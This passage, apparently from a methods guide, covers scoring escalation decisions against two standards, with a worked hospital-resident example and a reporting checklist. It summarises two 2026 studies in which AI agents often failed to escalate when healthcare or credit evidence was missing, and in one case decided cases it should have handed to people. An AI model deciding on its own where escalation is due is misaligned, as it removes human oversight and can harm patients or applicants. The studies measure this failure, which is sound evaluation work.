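| A correct answer arrives later for every case | Error rates for groups of similar cases, combined with the cost ratio | Panel that does not know the results | Luck decides the label in single cases |
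| No agreed correct answer exists | Several supervisors, with their votes kept | Written criteria | Supervisors apply different thresholds |
| Harm is rare but serious | Panel's estimate of the risk at the time | Written triggers for known dangers | Good results hide poor decisions |
| The supervisor is fallible and shadow answers are available | Gain from asking, averaged over similar cases | Outside panel | Recording the answer changes it |
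| The supervisor is fallible and shadow answers are unavailable | Outside panel | Double reading of a random sample | Panel and supervisor share blind spots |
| The ground is authority or a duty to notify | Written criteria | Review of documented exceptions | The list omits an important event |

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) is an example of the first setting. The researchers wrote 40 healthcare cases and turned them into 400 simulated episodes, some complete and others with missing, outdated or conflicting information. They decided the right action for each version in advance. The models they tested were highly accurate on the complete versions but often failed to escalate when they should have. This design is suited to comparing agents, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not show what would happen to patients.

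More than one row can apply to the same job. A resident on nights, for example, handles cases where serious harm is rare but possible, and she also has a duty to report deaths. A scorer should label these two kinds of case by different standards and report the results separately.

### Scoring under two standards

Even within one kind of case, the scorer should use two standards where possible and choose the main one before seeing results. For example, a panel might find 60 of a resident's 100 calls warranted, while the hospital's trigger list requires 50 of them.

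| | On the trigger list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel: warranted** | 45 | 15 |
| **Panel: unneeded** | 5 | 35 |

Her precision is 60% by the panel's standard and 50% by the list's. Averaging them to 55% would hide the more useful finding that the standards conflict on 20 calls. The 15 calls that only the panel judged warranted may reveal dangers missing from the list. The five that are warranted only under the list may be about deaths for which the attending had already agreed a plan. The scorer should also apply both standards to the sampled cases she handled alone, because a list that looks strict about the calls she made may still fail to flag many she should have made.

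If one resident scores better than another under both standards, the programme can be more confident in the ranking. If the order changes, the programme should not use the score to promote or hold back either resident until someone has read the disputed cases.

### What to report

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) is a good model for presenting results. It tests a system that checks credit applicants in seven Latin American countries. When an essential source of evidence does not respond, the system should escalate. A basic version decided 55.1% of 3,582 such cases anyway, with a 95% interval of 53.5% to 56.7%. Adding a layer that checked for and recovered missing evidence cut this to 6.5%. The paper also gives the range across five simulated sets of cases and reports that false alarms and missed warnings both fell, so the system did not improve simply by raising fewer warnings.

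A report on the earlier 1,000 decisions, if a resident had made them, would need at least these entries. The details are invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | A call was warranted if the risk at the time justified it or hospital rules required it |
| Cost ratio | 50, with results repeated at 25 and 100 |
| Standard | Majority of three outside attendings, with the hospital's trigger list as a second standard |
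| What judges could see | Chart up to the decision, without the resident's choice or the outcome |
| Agreement | Kappa, the number of split votes, and results for unanimous and split cases |
| Sampling | All 100 escalated cases and a random 90 of the 900 handled alone |
| Results and intervals | Precision 60% (50% to 69%); recall 67% (42% to 85%) |

The intervals in the last row account only for sampling error, not for mistakes in the standard, so the report should also give the standard's estimated error rates or state that nobody has measured them. For an agent, it should also list the model version, instructions, tools and number of runs.
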